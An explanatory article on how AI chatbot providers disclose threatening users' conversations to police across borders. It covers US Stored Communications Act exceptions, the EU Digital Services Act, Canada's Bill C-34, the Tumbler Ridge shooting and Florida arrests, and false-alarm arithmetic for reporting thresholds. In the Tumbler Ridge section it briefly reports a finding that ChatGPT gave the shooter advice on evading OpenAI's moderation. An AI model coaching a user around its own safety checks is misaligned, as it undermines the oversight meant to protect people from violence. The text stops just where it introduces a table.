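# Cross-border emergency data disclosure between AI providers and foreign police

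## From a flagged conversation to a police force in another country

In a cross-border emergency data disclosure, a company in one country gives a user's data to police in another because someone's life or safety is in danger. Telephone companies and email services have long had to deal with these disclosures, and AI chatbot companies now do too, because some people tell chatbots about violence they are planning. For example, Ali reported in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 after making threats on ChatGPT.

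The information can reach police abroad by five routes. The company can report what it has seen. The foreign police can ask the company directly, citing an emergency. Their government can ask the company's government for help under a treaty. Where the two countries have signed a data-access agreement, the foreign authorities can send the company an order. European Union law gives authorities in its member states a similar power. These routes differ greatly in speed and in how much checking they involve.

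### The parties

The user is the person who writes to the chatbot. In most cases relevant here, the user is the suspected source of the danger, but victims and novelists can also write messages about violence.

The provider is the company that runs the AI service and holds its users' conversations and account records. One brand can have several legally separate providers. According to OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests, most ChatGPT users get the service from a US company, but users who live in the European Economic Area or Switzerland get it from OpenAI Ireland Limited, which operates under Irish law.

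Police in the provider's home country can easily contact the company and ask a local court to order it to hand over data, but they usually have nobody to arrest locally. Police in the country where the danger is can go to the person's home if they learn the address, but the evidence is held by a company outside their reach.

Each police force's government has a central authority, the office that sends and receives treaty requests for evidence. In the United States, this is the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs. Each government also has courts that approve or refuse orders, and laws that govern what a provider may disclose and to whom.

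### Content and account records

Content is what a user wrote or uploaded and what the chatbot replied. Account records are other data about the user: name, email address, phone number, payment details, and IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection).

Police need both the message and the sender's name and address. A message in which a man names a colleague and a time may be evidence of a crime to prevent, but it seldom includes his address, and without the message police would have no reason to visit him. *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (김, 2026) reports that South Korean police used an IP address in 2026 to find a man who had threatened, in a chat with Claude, to blow up the headquarters of Anthropic, the US company that makes the chatbot.

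Account records can mislead police about who a user is, because people can sign up with a false name and a throwaway email address. An IP address identifies only a connection, which may belong to a family, an office or a privacy service in a third country. To identify the person, police normally ask the local internet company which customer was using the address at a given minute, so they also need the time of the session. Officers in the user's own country are the ones who can make that request quickly.

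US law makes account records easier for authorities to obtain than content. Authorities can compel a provider to hand over data through legal process, meaning a subpoena, court order or warrant. The Stored Communications Act (SCA), a 1986 US law, sets out when a provider may or must disclose users' content and account records. Under the SCA section *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* in the U.S. Code, US authorities need only a subpoena to obtain a user's name, address, session times, network address and means of payment. For other account records, they can get a court order if they offer "specific and articulable facts" that tie the records to an ongoing criminal investigation.

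Police generally need a warrant to obtain content. The U.S. Department of Justice's white paper *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) explains that a judge must find probable cause, based on a sworn statement, that a specific crime has occurred or is occurring and that the account contains evidence of it. The SCA still lets authorities use a subpoena for some stored content if they notify the user, but except in emergencies, OpenAI gives content to police only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. The warrant test suits an investigation better than a warning, because a man who writes about what he will do tomorrow may have committed the crime of making a threat, or no crime yet.

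Police who need time to obtain legal process can send a preservation request, which asks the provider to keep a copy of existing data in the meantime. The provider hands over nothing at this stage. OpenAI's US company keeps the data for up to 90 days, and for another 90 if the police renew the request.

### Referrals and emergency requests

A referral is a report that a provider sends to police on its own initiative. In an emergency request, police ask a provider for user data without a court order, saying that someone's life or safety is in danger.

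The two differ in who knows about the danger. Before a referral, the provider knows and the police do not. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company gets from a message to a report. Software flags a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and a small share of cases go on to a deeper investigation. If the risk of harm to others looks "imminent and credible", the company notifies police.

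In an emergency request, the police learn of the danger before the provider does, perhaps because a mother has found a note or a woman has shown officers a message from her former husband. They then have to persuade the provider to disclose a location or the rest of a conversation. OpenAI asks the officer to explain, among other things, why there is too little time for legal process and how the data would avert the harm. Anthropic likewise makes an exception to its requirement for legal process if it believes that an emergency may lead to imminent physical harm or death. Both companies' policies allow them to refuse a request.

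In its report on the second half of 2025, OpenAI counted 10 emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. Over the same six months, it disclosed data in 62 of 75 cases where authorities used legal process to seek content, and in 146 of 224 where they sought only account records. OpenAI does not explain why it disclosed nothing in response to the other nine emergency requests. Officers may have used the emergency channel for cases that could wait, or asked about accounts that did not exist. Ten requests are also too few to support firm conclusions. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026, up from 10, but still far fewer than the 766 requests for content or account records in the same period. None of these figures include referrals, which the company makes without a request.

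A provider that refers a conversation to police may have misread a stranger who was joking, angry or writing fiction. When the police contact the provider with an emergency request, the provider instead risks disclosing data to someone who isn't a police officer or doesn't have a real emergency.

### What a border changes

When the AI provider and the police are in the same country, the path from a flagged conversation to the police can be short. *You are never truly anonymous* (Constantin, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which Anthropic reported a chat where a woman allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a Florida sheriff's office, and deputies arrested her at home. If the officers wanted more information from the company, they could ask an American court for it.

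A state may not exercise its power, including police power, on another state's territory unless a rule or agreement permits it. Shurson (2025), in *Investigative Jurisdiction*, traces the classic statement of this rule to the *SS Lotus* case, an international judgment of 1927. The rule clearly covers an officer who crosses the border to seize a computer. It is less clear whether it also covers an order that an officer sends from his own country to a company abroad. Shurson argues that it does, because the order carries a threat of sanctions and is therefore more than a request.

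She also argues that the rule should be looser for digital evidence if the state has jurisdiction over both the crime and the provider, and if its order does not violate another state's sovereignty or the user's fundamental rights. Some states have acted without waiting for agreement. Belgian courts, for example, have ordered a US provider to turn over data or pay penalties.

The provider's home law may also forbid what the other country demands. Shurson gives the example of a murder in Paris in which the victim and the suspect both live in France. The police can get the suspect's emails fairly quickly if a French company holds them. If an American company does, US law generally bars it from disclosing them without an order from a US court, which the French police must seek through the US government.

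The legal scholars Swire and Daskal, in answers to foreign governments' questions, call the Stored Communications Act (SCA) a "blocking statute" because it can bar American providers from giving content to foreign governments. It applies even when a country is investigating its own citizen for a local crime, and even when that country's own court has ordered disclosure. A provider that hands over content anyway risks a civil suit. The SCA has an exception for emergencies, but for content it permits disclosure "to a governmental entity" (as reproduced by FindLaw), a term the act uses for US federal and state bodies. An American provider with an urgent message from abroad therefore has a legal reason to call the FBI first.

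Two governments can give a provider opposite instructions. The US Department of Justice acknowledged in 2019 that many US companies refused foreign orders for some kinds of data because they were concerned about liability at home, even when the company's headquarters were the case's only connection to the United States. In another of Shurson's examples, police in one country order a provider to disclose a foreigner's emails, but the foreigner's own country forbids it.

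Access to data usually depends on which company controls it and whose laws bind that company, more than on where it is stored. Shurson imagines a London suspect whose email provider is American, has an Irish subsidiary, and stores his data on servers in Iceland, Ireland and Britain, which gives four countries a possible claim. Under US law, the location of the servers is now mostly irrelevant. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they control in response to US legal process, even if it is stored abroad. It also permits data-access agreements with other countries.

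The traditional way around the obstacle is a request under a mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT), in which one government asks another to use its courts to obtain evidence. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, this can take many months, which is too slow when someone is in immediate danger.

### One case and six questions

Suppose a man in country B is talking to a chatbot run by a company in country A. At nine in the evening he writes that he has bought a knife and will be waiting in the car park tomorrow when his former boss leaves work. He gives the boss's first name. His account has an email address, a payment card and an IP address that points to a mid-sized town in B. Software flags the message, and by ten an employee in A has read it and believes it. The police in A have no power in that town, and the police in B, who could be at his door within the hour, don't know about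 him.

Any route between the company and those officers has to answer six questions.

- Who may send the data? The employee may be free to pick up the phone, or the law of A may require a court or a government office to release the conversation.
- Who may receive it? The local station in B could act fastest, but the company may have no idea which station that is, or whether the person who answers is a police officer. The law may also allow it to deal only with police in A, who must then pass the message on.
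- What data may travel? The threat alone would alarm the police in B without telling them whom to look for. The IP address and the payment card might be enough to find him, and months of his other conversations would expose a great deal that has nothing to do with the car park.
- On what proof? An employee's honest belief is a much lower standard than a judge's finding of probable cause. A low standard lets in more false alarms, and a high one may take longer to meet than the boss has.
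- How fast? He leaves work at about five the next day, so the police have some nineteen hours from the moment the employee reads the message. They will spend part of that time matching the IP address to a household.
- Who checks afterwards? If a judge has approved the disclosure, there is a record that someone can review. If the company volunteered the data, the user may be the only person with a motive to challenge it, and he can do so only if he learns of it. OpenAI normally notifies users before it answers a government demand, but may hold the notice back in an emergency where it could create danger.

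In a second version of the case, the software misses the message, and the man's sister, who has seen the knife, calls the police in B. The same six questions apply, but the officers now have to find the right company, prove who they are and convince an employee in A that the danger is real. If they fail, they can still use the formal routes.

The table compares the five routes on these questions and shows who starts each one. The answers for the blank cells depend on the law and practice behind each route.

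| Route | Who starts it | Who may send | Who may receive | What data | On what proof | How fast | Who checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | The provider | | | | | | |
| Emergency request | Police where the danger is | | | | | | |
| Treaty request (MLAT) | Police or prosecutors where the danger is, through their central authority | | | | | | |
| Order under a data-access agreement | Authorities in the partner country where the danger is | | | | | | |
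| Order under European Union law | A judge or prosecutor in an EU member state | | | | | | |

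## How a provider decides to report a threat

The employee in country A who read the message about the knife must now decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. In the United States and Canada, no general law settles that question, so she follows her employer's rules. Those rules can matter a great deal. OpenAI's staff read messages from the Tumbler Ridge shooter eight months before the attack, and the company banned the shooter's account without calling the police.

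### From a flag to a phone call

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, software flags a conversation and an employee reads it. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the reviewers of the shooter's account had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether the company should refer her to the police.

A company can ban a user without much certainty, because a mistaken ban only takes away a chatbot account. It wants more evidence before referring a user to police, because a referral can bring armed officers to a stranger's home. As a result, some users write things that are bad enough for a ban but not for a referral.

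A ban can also make the danger harder to see. The company stops receiving messages that might have revealed a plan, and the user learns that someone has noticed. She can then open another account or switch to a competitor's chatbot.

When deciding whether to refer a user to police, OpenAI looked for "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page on which the US law firm Edelson PC sought clients among the victims' families. A conversation has to meet every part of that test. A man who describes in detail a shooting he has planned for next spring does not meet it, because the harm is not imminent. A man who threatens to kill his neighbor tonight, but has written the same thing every Friday for a year, may not be credible. The test does not cover people who talk only about harming themselves.

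Anthropic's emergency exception also requires the company to believe that "providing such information without delay may avert that emergency", according to support documents quoted in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026). This condition makes sense, since police can do little with a warning that arrives too late or identifies nobody. But the passage is about how the company answers government requests, and Dellinger assumes that Anthropic applied the same standard when it reported a user on its own initiative.

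### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that draws on news reports and a court order.

Edelson PC, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the account and that some wanted to contact Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) describes a stronger allegation in the provincial government's lawsuit, which is that members of the safety team recommended calling the police and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders overruled them. The province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the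 same newspaper, so the two versions are not independent.

OpenAI's explanation is that its reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning" in what they could see at the time. The company also told the *Globe and Mail*, a Canadian newspaper, that referring users to police too often could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced.

OpenAI banned the account, and she opened a second one, which the company's system for catching returning banned users missed. In court filings in December 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused her prompts more than 1,800 times and had recommended professional help more than 500 times. It also said that she complained about newer versions of the chatbot, wrote that she would use a different AI model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90 percent. Bot Mutiny also cites a finding by the magazine *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT gave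 her advice on avoiding OpenAI's moderation.

OpenAI cites the refusals in its defense, and they suggest that the chatbot often withheld what she wanted. But 1,800 refusals to one person could also have prompted an employee to review her case again.

On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she shot her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to her former school, killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13, and shot herself. Dozens of other people were injured. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public, and it gave the account to the police. Altman later apologized in a letter published in a local newspaper for not alerting police to the account banned in June.

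### OpenAI's looser criteria

O'Leary sent her letter on 26 February, two days after Canadian ministers met the company. She wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria "more flexible", because a user who does not discuss "the target, means, and timing of planned violence" may still be about to commit it. Experts in mental health and behavior now help with difficult cases. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

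A user might spend several evenings describing a school shooting and mention a rifle in the house, but never give a date. A reviewer who needs a target, a weapon and a time would close the account without reporting the user. Under the newer approach, the reviewer can weigh the missing date against everything else. The man in the car park would meet either standard, because he named his former boss, the knife and the time.

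The change gives reviewers more room for judgment, but it makes their decisions harder for outsiders to check, because even experienced reviewers may disagree about whether a rambling conversation shows that someone is about to act, whereas anyone can see whether a message includes a date.

O'Leary dated the work on the criteria to "several months" before her letter, which probably puts it before the shooting. If so, OpenAI already had a standard that would have caught the account but had not reviewed the users it had banned under the old one. She did not mention such a review, but she promised better detection of returning users, regular checks on the thresholds in the flagging software, and a direct point of contact with Canadian police.

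Her statement about the June account has limited value as evidence. The people who made that judgment knew the outcome, which reviewers will not know when they read the next ambiguous conversation. It is also unclear what Canadian police would have done with a referral eight months before the attack, when the conversation may have been the only evidence of a crime.

### Two arrests in Florida

In two cases from 2026, a provider did report a threat. Both users lived in the same country as the provider, so neither report had to cross a border.

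Darren Zhou, 25, was a financial analyst at Goldman Sachs in West Palm Beach. After his girlfriend left him in March 2026, he began to talk to ChatGPT about her. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Flags Former Goldman Sachs Analyst's ChatGPT Murder Threats* (2026) quotes him as writing, "I'm gonna kill her by the end of this month". He described a plan to wait with flowers in the car park of her gym and to shoot her and then himself if she refused to take him back. He also said he had bought guns.

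OpenAI's software flagged a man's conversations, its reviewers read them, and the company reported him to the FBI. According to 凤凰网's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the arrest warrant, the FBI passed the records to the Palm Beach County sheriff about six days before his arrest on 29 May. Detectives found the same pattern in the chats and in text messages he had sent to his former girlfriend, and concluded that the threat was credible.

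Zhou pleaded guilty to three charges, including stalking and making written threats. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) reports that the judge gave him eight years of probation, the first two with an ankle monitor, and barred him from contacting the woman or possessing guns. His lawyer said he had never owned a gun.

It is unclear when the man wrote the message. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, places the chats in March. If that is right, his deadline of "the end of this month" had passed more than seven weeks before the sheriff's detectives saw the message, and the referral was far too slow to stop him from acting by then. If he wrote it in May, as the gradual escalation after the breakup may suggest, police reached him two days before the deadline.

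The second case, the threat against the Lee County sheriff's office, moved faster. The 30-year-old woman allegedly sent her first message to Claude at 5:10 a.m. on 26 September. About twenty hours later, she wrote that this was the last chance and that she had got a new gun that day. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and reviewers judged them serious enough to report. Deputies arrested her before the end of the month.

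Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of violence, a Florida felony punishable by up to 15 years in prison. The sheriff said she used Claude like a "diary" (Wilkins, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, 2026). This account comes from the arrest report and the sheriff, and Anthropic had not confirmed the case when Tech Times UK published *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026).

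The detectives investigating Zhou could check his chats against messages that a real woman had received. In the Lee County case, the alleged threats went to a chatbot, and someone who treats a chatbot as a diary may not expect anyone to read the threats or feel threatened by them. But a reviewer at Anthropic could not tell whether the new gun existed and had very little time to find out.

### The European duty to report

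Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, comes closest to a legal duty to make these reports. It applies when a "hosting service" provider becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion that a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The provider must promptly inform the authorities and give them all the relevant information it has.

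Under the article, the provider must contact police or judicial authorities in the EU member state where the crime is suspected, or where the suspect or victim lives or is located. If the provider cannot tell which country that is, it must contact the police in the country where it is established or has its legal representative, Europol (the EU's police agency), or both. If the man with the knife used ChatGPT in France, for example, OpenAI's Irish company would report him to the French authorities. If he had hidden his location, the company could report him to the Irish police, Europol, or both.

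This threshold is lower than OpenAI's because a suspicion is enough, and the crime only has to be likely, not imminent. However, another article of the Act rules out any general obligation to monitor what users store or send, so the duty to report depends on what the company already knows.

It is less certain whether a chatbot is a hosting service. The Act defines hosting as storing, at a user's request, information the user has supplied. It does not mention chatbots, and EU lawmakers adopted it a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A company could argue that it generates answers and keeps messages only as a by-product. But ChatGPT saves conversations so that users can return to them, and it accepts uploaded files, which looks much like storage at the user's request.

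The second argument seems stronger for saved conversations than for temporary ones. It does not matter here whether the chatbot's replies also count as hosted information, because the threat is in what the user typed. Until a court or regulator settles the question, a cautious provider has good reason to report European threats as if Article 18 applied.

### Canada's Bill C-34

After Tumbler Ridge, the Canadian government proposed a law that explicitly covers chatbots. *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), in its first-reading text of 10 June, would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. Section 17 would require the Commission to publish guidelines on when the operator of a regulated service "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police force. The guidelines would apply to content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is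 a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. They would also have to cover what information the operator should send and how.

The Commission must write these guidelines, but the word "should" leaves the company a choice. The bill requires chatbot operators to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a human being. It does not require operators to call the police. Section 52 also requires operators to carry out any further measures that the government sets by regulation for these situations, and this wording may be broad enough for a later government to make police reports compulsory without a new act.

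The guideline's threshold is much lower than the one OpenAI used in 2025. An operator needs only grounds to suspect a risk, and the danger does not have to be imminent. The June 2025 account would probably have met this threshold. But the bill, like the European law, does not require operators to search for harmful content.

Bill C-34 would also require operators to tell the Commission their criteria for notifying police, how many times they did so, and which forces they contacted. They would publish a version that omits the circumstances of individual cases and anything that could harm an investigation. OpenAI's published figures on government requests leave out its referrals, so these reports could give the public its first regular count of them.

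The bill is still some way from becoming law. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that the Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. By 5 December, the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The debate has centered on banning social media accounts for children under 16, and much less on reports to police. Geist also quotes an opposition member of Parliament who said that, by the government's own estimates, the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start making rules. Guidelines on calling the police are therefore unlikely before 2028.

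The bill may also face a constitutional challenge. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's effects on rights, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. That right restrains the state, and a company that follows a government guideline on when to call the police is harder to treat as a private informant than one that decides on its own.

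### The lawsuits over failure to warn

US law imposes no general duty on providers to report threats. Federal law requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material they discover, but not threats of murder. The Stored Communications Act permits some emergency disclosures but does not require them. Under ordinary negligence law, people usually have no duty to protect others from someone else's violence unless they have a special relationship with the victim or the attacker.

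The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court case. A patient told a university therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. Campus police detained him at the therapist's request but let him go, and nobody warned the woman. He killed her two months later. The court ruled that a therapist who learns of a serious danger from a patient must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning her or the police.

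Families and survivors from Tumbler Ridge want US courts to hold OpenAI responsible for a similar failure. Global News counted 37 claims in all in *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. In the suits filed on 2 September 2026, teachers, students and a principal alleged that the company made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). British Columbia sued on 21 September, seeking money for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

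OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in Canada because courts in British Columbia are "best suited" to questions of the province's own law and the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). If the US court agrees, Canadian judges may decide whether an American company had to warn Canadian police.

On 7 December, OpenAI also argued that it owed no duty to warn, saying it does not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens "a readily identifiable person". This raises two difficulties for the plaintiffs. First, a therapist has accepted one person as a patient and is trained to judge how dangerous he is, while OpenAI provides the same service to hundreds of millions of people. Second, a duty to warn a named woman is narrower than a duty to protect anyone whom a user might attack.

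The plaintiffs' best answer is that OpenAI did far more than carry messages. It built a system to find dangerous users, had staff read what this user wrote, considered calling the police and decided not to. On that view, the duty comes from what the company knew and chose to do, whether or not it resembles a therapist. But a ruling on those grounds could be awkward, since a company that never reads its users' conversations would have less to answer for.

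The public may soon be able to judge the June decision for itself. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to seal the shooter's conversations entirely and allowed redactions only for weapons instructions and the names of third parties. The complete logs remain under seal while the parties argue over redactions. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. Whether the Act applies affects how freely a provider may send conversations to police.

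### Lower thresholds and false alarms

One argument for a lower threshold is that a company has only part of the evidence. In Zhou's case, the police had the other part, on his former girlfriend's phone. Police can also look up whether someone owns a gun or has a history of violence, which a reviewer at a chatbot company usually can't do. If companies pass on weaker signals, police can combine them with what they already know. A missed warning may also lead to several deaths, a much greater harm than frightening one household with a needless visit.

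The argument against a lower reporting threshold is that serious attackers are so rare that lowering it mostly adds reports about people who would never have hurt anyone. A worked example shows how strong this effect can be, using invented numbers because companies do not publish the real ones.

Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and in a given month 50 of them tell it about serious violence they are planning. Monitoring software flags 40 of them, along with one in every thousand of the other users, who may be writing thrillers, venting or joking. That produces about 500,000 false flags.

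Employees then review the flagged conversations. Under a strict threshold, they refer 30 of the 40 real planners and 1 in 1,000 of the others. Under a loose threshold, they refer 36 of the 40 and 1 in 100 of the others.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real planners referred | 30 | 36 |
| Real planners missed | 20 | 14 |
| Other users referred | 500 | 5,000 |
| Share of referrals that concern a real planner | 5.7% | 0.7% |

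The last row follows from Bayes' rule. If *p* is the share of users who are planning violence, *s* the chance that the company refers a planner, and *f* the chance that it refers anyone else, the share of correct referrals is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is one in ten million, about 17 of every 18 referrals are mistaken even under the strict threshold, where the company refers only one innocent user in a million.

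The loose threshold catches six more planners and adds 4,500 mistaken referrals, or 750 for each additional planner. If one plan in five would have ended in a killing, and police prevented every one, there would be 3,750 mistaken referrals for each killing prevented.

The result depends heavily on how common real planners are. If there were 500 instead of 50, all else equal, 37.5 percent of strict referrals and 6.7 percent of loose referrals would concern a real planner. Better reviewers would also help, since they could catch more planners without referring more people who aren't planners. OpenAI's outside experts may have that effect, but no one can tell unless the company publishes its referral numbers and outcomes.

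Whether 750 mistaken referrals are too many depends on what police do with them. The harm is mainly a loss of privacy if an officer checks a name against gun and crime records and closes the file, but someone could be killed by mistake if officers arrive at night with weapons drawn. A low threshold is therefore easier to defend where police investigate before they visit, as the detectives did in Zhou's case. Police have less time to investigate when the threat is for the same night, and a provider usually cannot control how a foreign police force responds.

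*Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an Epoch Times opinion piece republished by a Canadian legal advocacy group, argues that penalties of up to 3 percent of global revenue would push companies to monitor more conversations and disclose more of them to police. 虎嗅网 adds that people who fear a report may stop talking about violent thoughts, including some who would have accepted help. According to OpenAI, the Tumbler Ridge shooter wrote that she would use another AI model when ChatGPT's answers became less useful to her. Users who fear the police could also switch, and their next provider might not read their conversations.

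## What US law lets a provider hand over in an emergency

Suppose country A is the United States and the reviewer decides to report the man with the knife. The Stored Communications Act (SCA) lets her company send his message to the FBI tonight, but not to the police in his town, the only officers close enough to stop him.

### The general ban

Section 2702 of the SCA (18 U.S.C. § 2702) bans disclosure in subsection (a) and then lists exceptions. A company that offers the public a communication, storage or processing service may not "knowingly divulge" the content of users' communications "to any person or entity", including police officers, journalists, employers and the user's parents. The ban does not cover accidental leaks or systems that a company runs only for its own staff.

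The ban on disclosing account records is narrower. The company may not knowingly give them to a "governmental entity", but the section lets it give them to anyone else.

A paraphrase counts as content too. The SCA's definition covers "information concerning the substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, a law firm's summary of a 2026 conference panel, applies that definition to chatbot conversations. If the reviewer phones the police in country B and tells them that a user plans to stab his former boss, she has disclosed content, even if she quotes none of the chat.

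### The emergency exceptions

Clause (b)(8) contains the emergency exception for content, and clause (c)(4) contains the one for account records. In almost the same wording, both allow a provider to disclose data to a governmental entity if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involves "danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" and "requires disclosure without delay".

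Good faith depends on what the provider honestly believed when it acted. If a reviewer mistakes a thriller writer's draft for a real plan and reports it, her company has not broken the law. If she thinks a user is harmless but reports him to please the police, the exception does not protect the company, even if the user later turns out to be dangerous.

The test used to be stricter. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, Congress created the first emergency exceptions in October 2001, six weeks after the 11 September attacks, and required a provider to "reasonably" believe that there was an "immediate" danger. Congress changed the test for content in 2002 and for account records in 2006. A judge can decide whether a belief was reasonable by asking what a sensible person would have concluded from the same messages, but it is much harder to prove that a company did not honestly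 believe what its reviewer wrote in the file.

The law no longer requires the danger to be "immediate", which helps a provider that reads a user's plan for a school shooting that mentions a rifle but no date. The provider can report the user if it honestly believes that the police need to know now. A shooting planned for months from now is a harder case, because there seems to be time to get a warrant. But the police cannot seek a warrant for a conversation they don't know about, so the provider has a decent argument for disclosing it without waiting.

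The SCA therefore limits how low any company can set its threshold for reporting users. A company that sent the FBI the conversations of every user its staff found worrying, without believing there was an emergency, would break the law.

The emergency exceptions cover danger to "any person", so the victim can be in another country or can be the user. A company that refers only threats against others is following its own policy, not a legal limit. The company may disclose only data "relating to the emergency". If a man threatens his boss in a message about a knife, that message qualifies, and so do his earlier messages about the boss, but his questions about his health or his divorce probably do not. Disclosure is optional, so the company may refuse even if the FBI describes a real emergency.

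### Why foreign police fall outside

Both exceptions apply only if the recipient is a governmental entity. *18 U.S.C. § 2711(4)* defines that term as "a department or agency of the United States", or of a state or one of its subdivisions, such as a county or city. The FBI and a Florida sheriff qualify, but police in Canada or South Korea do not.

Until 2006, the exception for content referred to a "Federal, State, or local governmental entity". Congress then deleted the first four words, which had become unnecessary because the definition of "governmental entity" now in section 2711 limited the term to the same governments. The source notes in the U.S. Code show that the same 2006 law amended that section. A provider could argue that Congress meant the deletion to include foreign governments, but that amendment is evidence against it.

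The definition has the opposite effect on account records, because the SCA bans providers from disclosing them only to governmental entities, meaning American ones. Clause (c)(6) also permits disclosure "to any person other than a governmental entity". The SCA therefore allows the company to give the man's name, email address and IP address to the police in country B without an emergency. American police would need a subpoena or an emergency to get the same data.

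One textual argument against this reading is that in 2018 Congress added clause (c)(7), which lets providers give account records to foreign governments under data-access agreements. The clause would have been unnecessary if providers could already send those records to any foreign government. But Congress added a parallel clause for content at the same time and may have wanted the two lists to match. The clear definition of a governmental entity seems the better guide.

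Account records alone may not achieve much. The company could tell the police in country B that a person at a certain IP address deserves their attention, but it could not explain why without disclosing content, and a duty officer is unlikely to send a car without a reason.

The SCA has no exception for warning the intended victim, so the reviewer may not call the former boss and describe the threat. The therapist in *Tarasoff* could have met his duty by warning the young woman. If a court imposed a similar duty on a provider covered by the SCA, the provider would usually have to meet it through the American authorities.

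There is a reasonable case for keeping foreign police out of the emergency exception. The exception depends on the provider's belief that there is an emergency, and no judge checks that belief before the data leaves. If Congress simply added foreign police, a company could send conversations straight to any government that described a dissident as a danger to life. Sending the data through a US agency first gives someone outside the company a chance to notice such a request, although it also takes some of the nineteen hours the boss has left.

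### Lawful ways round the gap

The reviewer's most useful option is to send the message to the FBI or another US agency. The ban in section 2702 applies to providers, so it does not stop the agency from passing the message to the police in country B. This is the only dependable option in the SCA that lets the company volunteer the full threat before anyone abroad has asked for it. The company then depends on the agency to forward the message quickly.

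She could also send the account records directly to the police in country B while the FBI handles the message. Officers there could then start matching the IP address to a household before they had all the facts. But the company's policy may require legal process even for account records, and European data protection law may restrict what it can send if the man lives in Europe.

Clauses (b)(9) and (c)(7) let a provider obey an order for content or account records from a foreign government that has a data-access agreement with the United States. But country B has to issue the order, so the clauses don't help when only the company knows about the man. They are more useful in the version where his sister calls the police.

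A provider may also disclose content with the "lawful consent" of the person who wrote it. Someone threatening violence is unlikely to consent, but a woman hiding from a violent husband could let the provider give her chats to local police. Justia's summary of the California case *Facebook, Inc. v. Superior Court* reports a ruling that users consent to disclosure of posts they have set to public. A chat that a user has published through an open link would probably qualify, but a private one would not. A provider could point to a line in its terms of service, but it would be risky to treat that as consent to send someone's private conversations to a foreign police force.

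The addressee or "intended recipient" of a message can also consent to its disclosure. If a chatbot provider is the recipient of everything users type, it could consent on its own behalf and disclose any of it. A court would have good reason to reject that reading because it would remove most of the ban's effect. People who type into a chatbot are also using a company's software, and few of them think they are writing to the company.

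Clause (b)(5) allows disclosure that is "necessarily incident" to running the service or to protecting the provider's own rights or property. It does not limit who may receive the data. The clause might have allowed disclosure about the South Korean man who threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters, because the building was the provider's own. A threat to stab a former boss does not endanger the provider's property. The provider might argue that disclosure protects it from a lawsuit, but "necessarily" sets a strict requirement.

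Finally, clause (b)(7) lets a provider give content about an apparent crime to "a law enforcement agency", a term that section 2711 does not define. A provider could argue that the term includes foreign police, but the clause covers only content obtained "inadvertently". A provider might meet that condition if an engineer came across a threat while fixing a fault, but would struggle to meet it if the provider ran software to look for threats and had staff read the results.

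The table applies the SCA to the man in the car park, assuming that the Act covers the chatbot and that nobody has consented.

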